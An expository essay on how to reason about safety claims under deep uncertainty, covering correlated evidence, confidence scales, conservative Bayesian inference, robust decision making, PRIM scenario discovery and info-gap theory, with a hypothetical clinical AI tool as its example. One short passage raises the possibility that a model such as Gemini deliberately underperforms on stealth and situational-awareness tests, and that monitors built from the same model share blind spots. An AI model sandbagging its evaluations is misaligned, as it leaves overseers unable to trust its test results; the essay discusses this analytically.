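Ord and colleagues' most useful advice is to find another argument that doesn't depend on the first. Giddings and Mangano did this for the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, with each new argument assuming that the previous one had failed. They first argued that any black holes the collider made would decay almost at once. If the black holes were stable instead, those made by the collider could be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless only if black holes lost their electric charge quickly, which physicists did not expect. If they did lose it quickly, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

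The operator could do something similar by adding a program that blocks dangerous doses whether or not anyone reads the advice. If the argument for each safeguard has a 5% chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is 0.25%. With P(X|not A) still at 20%, the chance of reaching the limit falls from 1% to about 0.05%. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance of a mistake in a drug table that the tool and the blocking program share. Each argument's total chance of failure is still 5%, but the chance that both fail rises to about 1.2%. The chance of reaching the limit is then about 0.24%, which is well below 1% but more than four times the figure for independent flaws.

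AI safety arguments can share a weakness in less obvious ways. In the DeepMind case, Gemini did poorly on tests of stealth and of situational awareness, and lacking either ability would be enough for reassurance. But both results would be unreliable if the model had deliberately done badly. An AI monitor built from the same model as the system it watches may have the same blind spots. Two different methods of testing the clinical tool depend on the same world model if both assume a fixed m.

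Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and that an analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent, and get 89.5%.

The result is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which is odd for a method meant to reward extra evidence. The multiplication gives zero confidence to the case where the evidence is not independent. The paper's own conservative rule for overlapping evidence, which takes the higher of the two figures, would give 95%.

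### Keeping confidence and likelihood apart

Climate scientists usually report the two kinds of doubt separately. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out separate scales for likelihood and confidence for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Likelihood terms stand for probabilities, so "very unlikely" means 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability.

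Under these rules, authors should give a likelihood for an event only when their confidence is high or very high. They should also grade a finding separately from any other finding it depends on, and remember that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty. The evidence on whether m stays fixed is limited and suggests that it doesn't, so the operator would have to leave out its likelihood of 1 in 20,000 and report only the evidence.

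This spares the operator from inventing a figure such as 5%. But a hospital that tolerates a 1 in 50 risk cannot compare "low confidence" with that limit, and someone still has to combine the scales in their head. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* notes complaints that IPCC authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear.

Words and numbers have both misled people. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that the planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "a fair chance" in different ways. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were too low, although engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

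Nuclear risk analysts sort the doubt by its source, using the first section's three categories of parameters, models and completeness. Ord and colleagues' P(not A) combines most of this doubt into a single probability, which makes the arithmetic easy but gives an operator little idea of what to do next.

To address possible omissions from an analysis, the NRC recommends monitoring, feedback and corrective action alongside the margins and bounding calculations described earlier. Monitoring works well for a slow decline in clinicians' attention if someone audits consultations in which nobody reported a problem. It works less well for the faulty update, because 19 errors could get through in the first week.

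### The dispute over numerical confidence

Safety engineers have argued for years about whether to put a number on confidence in a safety case. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) favours a formal treatment because people can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true. Such work led to conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only beliefs they can defend. They then use the prior that makes the system look worst while still fitting those beliefs.

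Suppose the operator's release tests make it 90% sure that each update has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious fault, and that it has no view about the other 10%. It has also seen 12 updates without a fault. If the remaining 10% sits on some higher fault rate y, the chance that the next 12 updates are clean too is

[0.9 × 0.999^24 + 0.1 × (1 − y)^24] / [0.9 × 0.999^12 + 0.1 × (1 − y)^12].

The chance of no faulty update in the coming year is lowest, at about 0.96, when the fault rate y is about 6%. A much higher rate would probably have produced a faulty update already, while a rate of 6% has almost an even chance of producing none in 12 updates. So the worst-case chance of a faulty update in the coming year is about 4%, down from 11% before the 12 clean updates.

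Salako and Muhammad (2025) caution in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that such results are conservative only for a particular claim, body of evidence and statistical model. The model here assumes that updates are independent and that each has the same chance of a fault. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the independence assumption and finds that, when other evidence is weak, failure-free runs can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence. A long run of successes may mean that the software is reliable, or that the runs were so alike that they amounted to very few tests.

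The NASA study *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 techniques and found counterexamples to nine. The other three had no example that the study could fairly adapt. In one case, an argument covered 21 hazards and the evidence on one of them was bad, yet the technique gave the safety claim a score of 0.77 out of 1. Relabelling 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system, lowered the score to 0.08.

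In another counterexample, this one involving scope error, Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, but the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. They found no trustworthy source for the input numbers that such techniques need, and concluded that nobody should rely on the techniques when deciding whether to deploy a critical system.

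Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should check the logic first and calculate confidence only if the argument passes. An argument with 0.1% confidence in its hazard list would fail that check before anyone calculated an overall figure. This reply deals with the extreme cases but not with the lack of trustworthy inputs to the calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby still treat those inputs as subjective judgements. Graydon and Holloway had proposed three tests for any technique that calculates confidence: whether different people get similar results, whether equally acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with low confidence have more accidents. Checking the logic first doesn't show that a technique would pass these tests.

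### Numerical confidence in frontier AI

In 2025, Barrett and colleagues tried the calculation on a small part of a frontier AI safety case's argument about cyberattacks. This part supports the claim that a developer can take its model offline within seven days of a new type of AI-enabled attack. The developer has one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. This part has seven components, including the supporting assumptions.

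To reach 95% confidence overall, each of the seven components needs about 99.3%, since 0.993^7 ≈ 0.95. Multiplying assumes independence, which is doubtful here because all three tasks may share the same people and budget. Adding up the doubts gives a lower bound on overall confidence without assuming independence, and it leads to almost the same requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use, but they think this kind of calculation is right for this example, where every stage has to succeed. A full safety case would have many more components.

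Barrett and colleagues propose getting the starting probabilities from a panel of experts played by language models. Other people can rerun the panel, which helps with repeatability, but Graydon and Holloway point out that a technique that always answered "medium" would also be perfectly repeatable. Language models trained on similar text may also share mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

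Barrett and colleagues also suggest adding "contextual doubt" to the kinds of doubt in Assurance 2.0, to cover changes in the outside world that a developer can't control, such as new types of attack. Developers can't test a model for attacks nobody has thought of, so the safety case relies on monitoring after release. The developer then has to assess the risk that monitoring will miss an attack, which is difficult without knowing what the attack would look like. They suggest that one option is to rely more on resilience, and argue that the damage would be tolerable even if an unforeseen attack got through.

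## Testing a policy across many futures and describing where it fails

The operator of the clinical tool had to guess the chance that its model was wrong. Robust decision making (RDM) doesn't need such a guess at the start. Analysts run a proposed policy through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of assumptions and find out which ones make the policy fail. They then change the policy and run it again.

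Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed RDM around 2000 at RAND, an American research organisation. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe it as running the analysis "backward", because analysts usually agree on a forecast first and then choose the best policy for it. With the usual order, people who dispute the forecast may never discuss the policy, and agreement on a wrong forecast may lead to a policy that fails. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) says the goal is to choose actions that manage uncertainty, instead of relying on science to remove it.

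The method goes back to an argument over combat simulations. In 1982, while the British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged its modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations provided insight, not predictions. Bankes later described how a model can be useful even if nobody can validate it. In exploratory modelling, analysts work out what would follow from each of many sets of assumptions, without treating any set as the correct one. The operator can use N × p × m this way. The first section used it to forecast 2 uncaught errors a year, but it also gives the number of errors for any other values of p and m.

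### Uncertainties, levers, relations and measures

An RDM study starts with four inputs, which the people affected by the decision help to define.

| Input | Meaning | In the clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainties | What the decision makers don't control | p from 1 to 10 in 100,000; m from 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Policy levers | What they can change | Use the tool alone, or add a dose check |
| Relations | How outcomes depend on the uncertainties and levers | N × p × m, halved by the dose check |
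| Measures | How they judge the outcomes | Uncaught serious errors a year, with a limit of 10; yearly cost |

Suppose the dose check is a program that costs $400,000 a year and stops half of the serious errors clinicians miss, and that each uncaught error costs the operator $100,000. Each pair of values for p and m is one future. Here are three.

| Future | Errors, tool alone | Errors, with check | Cost, tool alone | Cost, with check | Regret, tool alone | Regret, with check |
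|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2, m = 0.1 | 2 | 1 | $0.2m | $0.5m | 0 | $0.3m |
| p = 4, m = 0.25 | 10 | 5 | $1.0m | $0.9m | $0.1m | 0 |
| p = 6, m = 0.5 | 30 | 15 | $3.0m | $1.9m | $1.1m | 0 |

Regret is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future. The tool alone has a regret of up to $1.1 million, and the tool with the check at most $0.3 million. An operator that wants to keep its largest possible regret small would buy the check.

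Satisficing means asking only whether an option meets a requirement, in this case fewer than 10 errors. The tool alone meets it in one of the three futures, and adding the check raises this to two. In the worst future, 15 errors still get through with the check, even though its regret is zero. Zero regret means only that no other option on the list did better, so it is a poor substitute for a safety limit.

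If the operator samples p and m evenly across their full ranges, the tool alone reaches the limit in about 59% of cases, and adding the check lowers this to about 29%. RDM can show this trade-off, but the operator still has to decide whether the improvement is worth $400,000 a year or look for a third option.

### Two water plans

In 2005, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, drew up a long-range plan that ignored climate change. According to Lempert and colleagues, RAND later ran the plan through 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water and the agency's ability to carry out its projects. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost was at least 20% above its best estimate. The plan failed in 120 of the 200 cases.

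RAND's analysts had varied six uncertain quantities, but a combination of three accounted for the failures. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, the amount of it soaking into the ground had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to reduce imports by more than the agency expected. If only one or two of these things happened, the plan did reasonably well. The agency decided to expand its water recycling and storage sooner and to revise the plan as conditions changed, which reduced the number of failures to 25. RAND says the analysis helped win support even from customers who doubted climate change, though RAND is describing its own work.

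A much larger study tested the management of the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people, in 23,508 futures. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river's main dams, and seven states ran the study from 2010 to 2012. They combined many possible sequences of river flow with six levels of demand and two sets of operating rules, and simulated each future month by month to 2060. One requirement was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet.

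Existing management was likely to fail this requirement if both the long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and the flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,200 cubic metres.) These conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so they were realistic.

The study compared four packages of measures such as desalination and water conservation. In futures with declining flow, the two packages that protected the lake best cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmentally focused measures cost about $5 billion but protected the lake less well. In some of the driest futures, none of the packages was enough.

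The Bureau of Reclamation has continued to use these methods. Its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), part of the draft review of how to run the river after 2026, uses robustness analysis to measure how well each alternative meets its goals across a broad range of flows, and vulnerability analysis to identify the flows in which the alternative is likely to fail. The Bureau published the final review in July 2026. According to its *Executive Summary*, even "large and unprecedented reductions" in water use may not stabilise the reservoirs in critically dry futures. A planner who reported only the best alternative's overall score could easily have left this out.

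### Finding the failures with PRIM

Nobody can read 23,508 results one by one, so analysts need a short description of the failures. Benjamin Bryant and Lempert set out a method for producing one, called scenario discovery, in a 2010 paper. In *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, Bryant (2009) defines a scenario as a set of conditions in which a policy performs poorly. An algorithm finds these scenarios in the results, whereas planners usually write scenarios in advance as stories.

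The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It describes failures with a "box", a set of lower and upper limits on the inputs. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, explain how it works:

1. The analyst labels each run as a failure or not.
2. PRIM starts with a box that contains every run.
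3. For each numerical input, it considers cutting a thin slice off the top or the bottom of the box. It makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures inside.
4. It repeats this many times, which produces a series of smaller and smaller boxes.
5. The analyst chooses one box from the series.

PRIM is "patient" because each slice is thin, so a single bad cut does little damage. The algorithm can later paste slices back on if that improves the box.

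Two numbers describe how good a box is:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box.

The analyst also wants few limits, because a box with nine of them is hard to explain to anyone.

In the clinical example, a run is a failure if the expected number of uncaught errors is at least 10. The table shows what happens if each cut removes 10% of the remaining runs and the sample is very large.

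| Cuts | Box (p per 100,000) | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All cases | 59% | 100% |
| 2 | p at least 1.9, m at least 0.095 | 73% | 100% |
| 4 | p at least 2.7, m at least 0.14 | 86% | 96% |
| 6 | p at least 3.4, m at least 0.17 | 95% | 85% |
| 8 | p at least 4.1, m at least 0.20 | 99% | 72% |

The first two cuts remove no failures. When p is below 1.9 in 100,000, even the highest value of m gives fewer than 10 errors, and when m is below 0.095, even the highest value of p gives fewer than 10. After that, each cut that raises the density also removes some failures.

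An analyst would probably round the limits. The box "p at least 4 in 100,000 and m at least 0.25" has a density of 100%, because its mildest case has exactly 10 expected errors and every other case has more. But it covers only about 63% of the failures. The box "p at least 3 in 100,000 and m at least 0.2" covers about 83% and has a density of about 95%. If the operator used the first box as a warning sign, it would never raise a false alarm within the model, but it would miss more than a third of the failing cases. The second box would miss about a sixth and raise a few false alarms.

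### Testing which limits matter

Chance patterns in the sample can also lead PRIM to restrict an input that has nothing to do with the failures. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) notes this tendency to overfit and proposes discarding any box with a limit that fails a statistical test.

Bryant and Lempert tested a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They varied nine inputs across 882 runs, and the policy was unacceptably expensive in 89 of them. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to the open-source toolkit EMA Workbench, repeats the analysis on their data. One resulting box had four limits and contained 87 runs, of which 67 were failures.

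The first test reran PRIM on ten resamples of the data. Three of the limits appeared every time, and the fourth, on the cost of producing biofuel, appeared in nine of the ten.

The second test removed one limit at a time, which makes the box larger and usually lowers its density. It then calculated the probability that 87 runs drawn at this lower density would include 67 or more failures. This probability was less than 1 in 100,000 for three of the limits but about 16% for the production cost, so the analyst dropped that limit. These probabilities are only a rough guide, because PRIM had chosen the limits using the same runs. The two tests also gave conflicting results for the production cost, so the analyst still had to use judgement.

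The final box had three limits, 76% coverage and 72% density. The policy tended to be too expensive when cheap biomass was scarce, additional biomass was expensive, and demand for transport responded little to price. This description is useful but leaves out 21 of the 89 failures, and PRIM could not find a second box good enough to describe them.

### Why 59% is not a probability of failure

The operator chose the ranges for p and m, and chose to sample them evenly. Nothing about the tool or the clinicians justifies either choice. The table shows how the share of failures changes when the operator samples differently.

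| Range of p (per 100,000) | Range of m | Sampling | Cases that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.05 to 0.5 | Even | 59% |
| 1 to 5 | 0.05 to 0.5 | Even | 32% |
| 1 to 20 | 0.05 to 0.5 | Even | 78% |
| 1 to 10 | 0.05 to 0.5 | Even on a logarithmic scale | 24% |

Sampling on a logarithmic scale draws a value of p between 1 and 2 as often as one between 5 and 10. This is just as reasonable as even sampling when people disagree about a quantity by a factor of ten. All four rows use the same tool and have the same boundary between success and failure, p × m = 1 in 100,000.

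Coverage and density depend on the sampling too. On the logarithmic scale, the box starting at p = 4 and m = 0.25 still has a density of 100%, but its coverage falls from 63% to 49%. The other box's density falls to about 88% and its coverage to about 75%.

Risk is commonly reported as the percentage of simulated runs that cross a threshold, such as a reservoir falling too low to generate power. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) cautions that this practice has limitations under deep uncertainty. The Bureau still publishes the percentage of futures in which each alternative meets its goals, but it also gives the conditions in which the alternative fails. Its draft review (Bureau of Reclamation, 2026) leaves readers to judge how likely those conditions are.

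People can bring in probabilities at this later stage, when they know which ones matter. Suppose the operator tolerates a 1 in 50 chance of 10 or more errors in a year. Anywhere in the box that starts at p = 4 and m = 0.25, the chance of that many errors is at least 54%. So the operator can use the tool alone only if it thinks the chance of being in this box is below about 4%, since 0.04 × 0.54 is about 0.02. Failures outside the box would lower this limit. People who can't agree on a full probability distribution for p and m may still agree that the chance of being in the box is above 4%, or that it is well below it.

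RAND used this approach in 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Lempert and colleagues report that two of the 17 uncertain inputs mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing losses above $40 billion, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. The guarantee would save them money if Congress paid almost any other share. Congress renewed it. RAND showed that the official conclusion depended on one unlikely assumption, and could do so without predicting what a future Congress would do.

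### What the runs leave out

The operator can find only the failures that its model and ranges allow. In the sampled cases, m stops at 0.5, and no tool with an error rate below 2 in 100,000 fails. The operator might wrongly conclude from this that a better tool would solve the problem. If the error rate fell to 1 in 100,000 and clinicians stopped checking altogether, the expected total would be 10, as the first section showed. Extending the range of m to 1 raises the share of cases that fail from 59% to 78%, and failures then appear at error rates just above 1 in 100,000.

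The operator could allow for a link between p and m by adding a switch to the model that selects either independent values or Lijo's formula, which keeps p × m constant. PRIM would then treat that choice as one more uncertain input. This is an advantage of RDM over methods that need a single agreed model.

PRIM needs a small adjustment to handle such switches. Removing one of two models cuts away half the runs at once, while a cut along p or m removes only a thin slice, so the switch can look like the best cut merely because it is so large. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen recommend scoring each cut by

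(new density − old density) ÷ number of runs removed.

They tested the new rule with 20,000 runs of a European energy system model that has 46 inputs, some of them switches. The new rule produced boxes with better coverage and density than the original rule did.

However many models the operator includes, no run will contain the faulty update unless someone thinks to add it.

Boxes also fit some failure regions badly. In the clinical example, the region has a curved edge, so no box can contain all the failures and nothing else. The rule that p × m is at least 1 in 100,000 has 100% coverage and 100% density. The operator can find this rule by looking at the formula, but nobody can do that with a simulator with dozens of inputs.

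One remedy is to let the algorithm make slanted cuts, which combine several inputs. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) uses eight artificial failure regions with tilted or curved edges, designed to test such methods. The slanted algorithm it tested did not outperform PRIM or CART, an older method that splits the runs into a tree of boxes. Slanted cuts are also harder to explain, because each one limits a weighted sum of several inputs.

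### Do decision makers use these scenarios?

Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, studied how people respond to this extra complexity. In two experiments, users preferred scenarios that combined inputs to make them simpler and more accurate, but mainly when the inputs were similar in kind. A software error rate and a clinician's attention are not obviously similar, but their product is easy to interpret as the rate at which serious errors get through.

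Parker and colleagues also interviewed experts, who saw uses for both written scenarios and scenarios found by an algorithm. The experts found the written scenarios easier to understand and most useful for deciding what an analysis should cover. They thought the algorithm's scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding and choosing between trade-offs.

This is encouraging, but preferences and opinions about usefulness don't show that anyone made a better decision. Lempert was also one of the researchers. Two years later, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) observed in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* that little research had tested the effects of giving people scenarios or forecasts. An operator can therefore justify scenario discovery as a way to find out how a claim fails, but has much less evidence that readers will act on the result.

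### Is robustness a good reason to choose a policy?

The parts of RDM covered so far only describe options. For choosing among them, RDM's developers tend to recommend robust satisficing, which means preferring the option that gives acceptable results over the widest range of futures. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines whether this is a rational way to choose. It argues that the case for robust satisficing has to be theoretical, because the method is too new to have a track record and many of the decisions it informs will take decades to play out.

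The main rival is expected utility theory, under which policymakers weight each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the best average. In *Climate Matters* (2012), the philosopher John Broome concedes that the evidence on climate change does not determine all the probabilities, but advises policymakers to use their best guesses: "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded".

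Supporters of RDM object that the best policy for one set of guesses may be disastrous under another set that fits the evidence equally well. Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection also counts against several other rules for choosing with a set of probability distributions. One rule permits any option that is best under at least one of the distributions, so it may rule out almost nothing. Another picks the option with the best worst case, so it ignores how the options do under moderate assumptions. In both cases, one or two extreme distributions can outweigh all the rest.

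Robust satisficing avoids this by counting how many futures or distributions an option does well in, but this amounts to treating them as equally likely. Suppose one operator scores an outcome as 1 if there are fewer than 10 errors and 0 otherwise, treats every sampled case as equally likely, and maximises the average score. It will always make the same choice as an operator that picks the option with the most cases of fewer than 10 errors, even if the second operator claims to use no probabilities.

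This can change the decision. Suppose the operator has to choose between the dose check and a confirmation screen that keeps m at or below 0.14.

| Sampling of p and m | Dose check meets the limit | Confirmation screen meets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 71% of cases | 73% of cases |
| Even on a logarithmic scale | 92% of cases | 91% of cases |

The confirmation screen is more robust with even sampling, and the dose check is more robust on the logarithmic scale. The differences are small, but if an operator follows the rule strictly, which safeguard it buys will depend on an arbitrary sampling choice.

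Mogensen and Thorstad consider a reply for the version of the rule that counts probability distributions instead of futures. Perhaps no single distribution is correct, because the evidence is vague, and so the weights on the distributions are not probabilities of anything being true. But RDM's supporters often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that there are correct ones. If so, the weights amount to probabilities, and they can be used to average the distributions into one. For example, if two distributions have equal weight and put the chance of harm at 1% and 20%, the overall chance is 10.5%, and the operator is back to the single best guess it wanted to avoid.

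The reply doesn't help when the operator counts futures, because only one future will happen. The objection is therefore strongest against the most common form of RDM. But this objection to choosing an option by its score doesn't apply to the boundary p × m = 1 in 100,000, because the operator can report that without weighting any futures.

#### Why settle for good enough?

An analyst could instead count the futures in which an option is the best available, rather than those in which it is acceptable. Supporters of RDM often cite the economist Herbert Simon, who recommended satisficing when people come across options one at a time and must decide when to stop looking. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that this doesn't justify satisficing when all the options are available from the start. A careless version of the rule would even let the operator choose a safeguard that allows 8 errors in every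 future over one that costs the same and allows 4. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as a minimum requirement and choosing among the options that meet it on other grounds, such as ruling out those that are worse in every future.

They find a better argument for satisficing in voting theory. If we treat each probability distribution as a voter and each votes only for its favourite option, similar options can split the vote. Suppose 60% of the voters prefer a combination of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. The combination wins, but if someone offers two versions of it, each may get 30%, and the tax alone wins even though most voters prefer the combination. If voters can instead approve every option they find acceptable, both versions keep most of their support. Policies are especially prone to vote splitting because anyone can divide one policy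 into many slightly different versions.

The argument works only if "acceptable" has a fixed meaning, and RDM studies often define it by regret, which depends on the other options. Suppose the operator accepts any regret up to $300,000. The dose check is then acceptable in all three futures from the earlier table, and the tool alone in two. Now a supplier offers a third option that would cost only $100,000 in the mildest future but much more than either existing option in the other two. The regret of the dose check in the mildest future rises to $400,000, so it is acceptable in only two futures and ties with the tool alone, even though neither option has changed.

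Lempert, Popper and Bankes defended regret by arguing that decision makers don't want their choices to look foolish afterwards next to what they could have done. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed threshold matters more, especially for catastrophes, which are just as bad when no better option was available. The operator's limit of 10 errors is already a fixed threshold, so a new product on the market can't make a failing tool pass.

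They do not conclude that robust satisficing is the right rule. Approval voting may be better than voting for a single favourite, but other voting methods need no threshold of acceptability, and one of them may be better still. A threshold also does not show how badly an option fails. With a limit of 10, a future with 11 uncaught errors counts the same as one with 50.

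## How much error a claim can absorb

The clinical tool stays within its limit as long as p × m is below 1 in 100,000, and the operator estimates it at 2 in 1,000,000. The claim may therefore hold even if p or m is higher than estimated. Info-gap theory is a way to measure how much higher they can go, without using probabilities.

Yakov Ben-Haim, a professor of mechanical engineering at the Technion, published the general theory in 2001. By his own account in *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, it grew out of work on the reliability of mechanical systems, and researchers have since applied it to conservation, medicine, finance and other fields. An "info-gap" is the difference between what people know and what they need to know to decide responsibly. The theory is meant for cases where nobody can give reliable probabilities or identify the worst case. The analyst starts from a best estimate, allows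 for larger and larger errors in it, and finds the point at which the requirement fails.

### How the calculation works

Ben-Haim explains the method in a chapter of the 2019 handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*. An analyst needs a model that predicts the outcome, a requirement the outcome must meet, and a description of how reality could differ from the estimates. For the clinical tool, the model is N × p × m and the requirement is at most 10 expected uncaught errors a year. Suppose p and m may each differ from their estimates by up to a fraction h of the estimate, where h is called the horizon of uncertainty.

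For each h, the possible pairs of p and m form a set:

U(h) = all pairs (p, m) with |p − 0.00002| ≤ 0.00002 × h and |m − 0.1| ≤ 0.1 × h,

leaving out negative values and values of m above 1. At h = 0 the set contains only the estimates. As h grows, each new set contains all the smaller ones. The analyst sets no upper limit on h, because that would mean knowing how wrong the estimates can be.

The robustness of an option q is the largest h at which every member of the set still meets the requirement:

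ĥ(q, L) = max { h : harm(q, u) ≤ L for every u in U(h) }.

Here u is one possible state of the world, in this case a pair of values for p and m, and L is the limit on harm. The most harmful pair in the set has both rates as high as they can go, so the expected total is at most

1,000,000 × 0.00002(1 + h) × 0.1(1 + h) = 2(1 + h)².

This reaches 10 when h = √5 − 1, or about 1.24. The claim therefore holds even if both rates are about 124% above their estimates, which would put p at about 4.5 in 100,000 and m at about 0.22.

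A stricter limit leaves less room for error.

| Limit on expected uncaught errors a year | Tolerated error in both rates |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 100% |
| 10 | 124% |
| 20 | 216% |

The first row illustrates what Ben-Haim calls zeroing. The operator predicts 2 errors, so a promise of no more than 2 fails if the operator has underestimated one rate even slightly and hasn't overestimated the other. Ben-Haim concludes that under deep uncertainty people shouldn't choose between options by comparing predicted outcomes. He accepts that someone with a correct model doesn't need info-gap theory.

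Ben-Haim calls the corresponding measure for good surprises opportuneness, the smallest h at which some better-than-expected result becomes possible. For example, the expected total could fall to 1 if both rates were about 29% below their estimates. Opportuneness matters much less than robustness for a safety claim, though Ben-Haim suggests using it to choose between equally robust options.

### What the tolerated error depends on

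The 124% figure depends on a fairly weak requirement. If the expected total is 10, more than half of all years will have 10 or more errors. If the operator instead requires at most a 1 in 50 chance of 10 or more errors in a year, the expected total has to stay below about 4.6, and the tolerated error falls to 52%.

It also depends on how the operator lets the errors grow. The evidence for m is much weaker than the evidence for p, so it may seem odd to allow both the same percentage error. Ben-Haim's formulas can give each quantity its own scale. If m's error grows three times as fast as p's, the limit is where

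2(1 + h)(1 + 3h) = 10,

which gives h = 2/3. The claim then survives p being 67% above its estimate together with m being 200% above its own.

| Assumption about the errors | Tolerated h | p at the limit (per 100,000) | m at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates uncertain, same scale | 1.24 | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Only m uncertain | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Only p uncertain | 4 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Both uncertain, m on three times the scale of p | 0.67 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
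| Both uncertain, h limits the combined error √(a² + b²) | 1.75 | 4.5 | 0.22 |

In the last row, a and b are the fractional errors in p and m. An operator that used this rule would let the pairs spread out from the estimate in a circle instead of a square.

Every row describes the same tool, and p × m at the limit is always 1 in 100,000. The operator can say the claim tolerates an error of 400%, which sounds much better than 124%, only by assuming that one of the two rates is exactly right.

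The claim can still hold when an error exceeds the tolerance. If p is 9 in 100,000, or 350% above its estimate, the expected total is still only 9 as long as m is 0.1. In the range of futures that the previous section sampled evenly, the set U(1.24) contains no failures, but only about 36% of the cases that meet the limit. A reader who knows only the 124% figure can't tell what happens outside that set.

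#### Can the method handle a wrong relation?

An info-gap set can contain curves as well as numbers, so it can cover some structural errors. In one of Ben-Haim's examples, an engineer trusts the middle of a probability distribution but not the shape of its tails, and the set contains every distribution whose tails differ from the estimate by at most a fraction h.

The operator could treat m the same way, as an unknown function of p that stays within a band around 0.1. The worst case is still 2(1 + h)², so the claim holds however m depends on p, as long as m stays at or below 0.22 and p at or below 4.5 in 100,000. Lijo's reviewer, whose miss rate doubles when the tool's error rate halves, is inside that band with m at 0.2, but clinicians who stop checking are far outside it.

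The faulty update shows the effect of a scope error. It would add about 190 serious errors to the usual 20, so p would average about 21 in 100,000 over a full year, roughly ten times the estimate. U(h) contains this value only when h is far above 1.24. The operator could calculate the tolerance correctly without considering such an update, and so would not know that a single bad week could exceed it.

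### When two safeguards change places

The previous section compared two safeguards, a dose check that halves the number of uncaught errors and a confirmation screen that keeps m at or below 0.14. With the dose check, the expected total is at most

(1 + h)².

With the screen it is at most

2(1 + h)² while h is below 0.4, and 2.8(1 + h) after that,

because once m has reached 0.14 only p can make things worse.

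| Limit on expected errors | Tolerated error with dose check | Tolerated error with confirmation screen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 0% |
| 5 | 124% | 79% |
| 7.84 | 180% | 180% |
| 10 | 216% | 257% |

At the best estimates, the dose check is better, with 1 expected error against the screen's 2. But errors in p and m multiply each other when the operator relies on the dose check, while the screen caps how much m can contribute. The dose check tolerates more error in p and m if the limit is stricter than 7.84, and the screen tolerates more if it is looser. This assumes the screen does hold m at 0.14, which the operator would have to test.

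Ben-Haim's example is an electric switch that has to move at least a given distance. He predicts that a new design will move 6 units and the existing one 3, but the new design's stiffness is more uncertain. The new design is more robust than the existing one if the switch has to move more than 2.4 units, and less robust if it has to move less. He calls this an innovation dilemma because the option that looks better is also the one people know less about.

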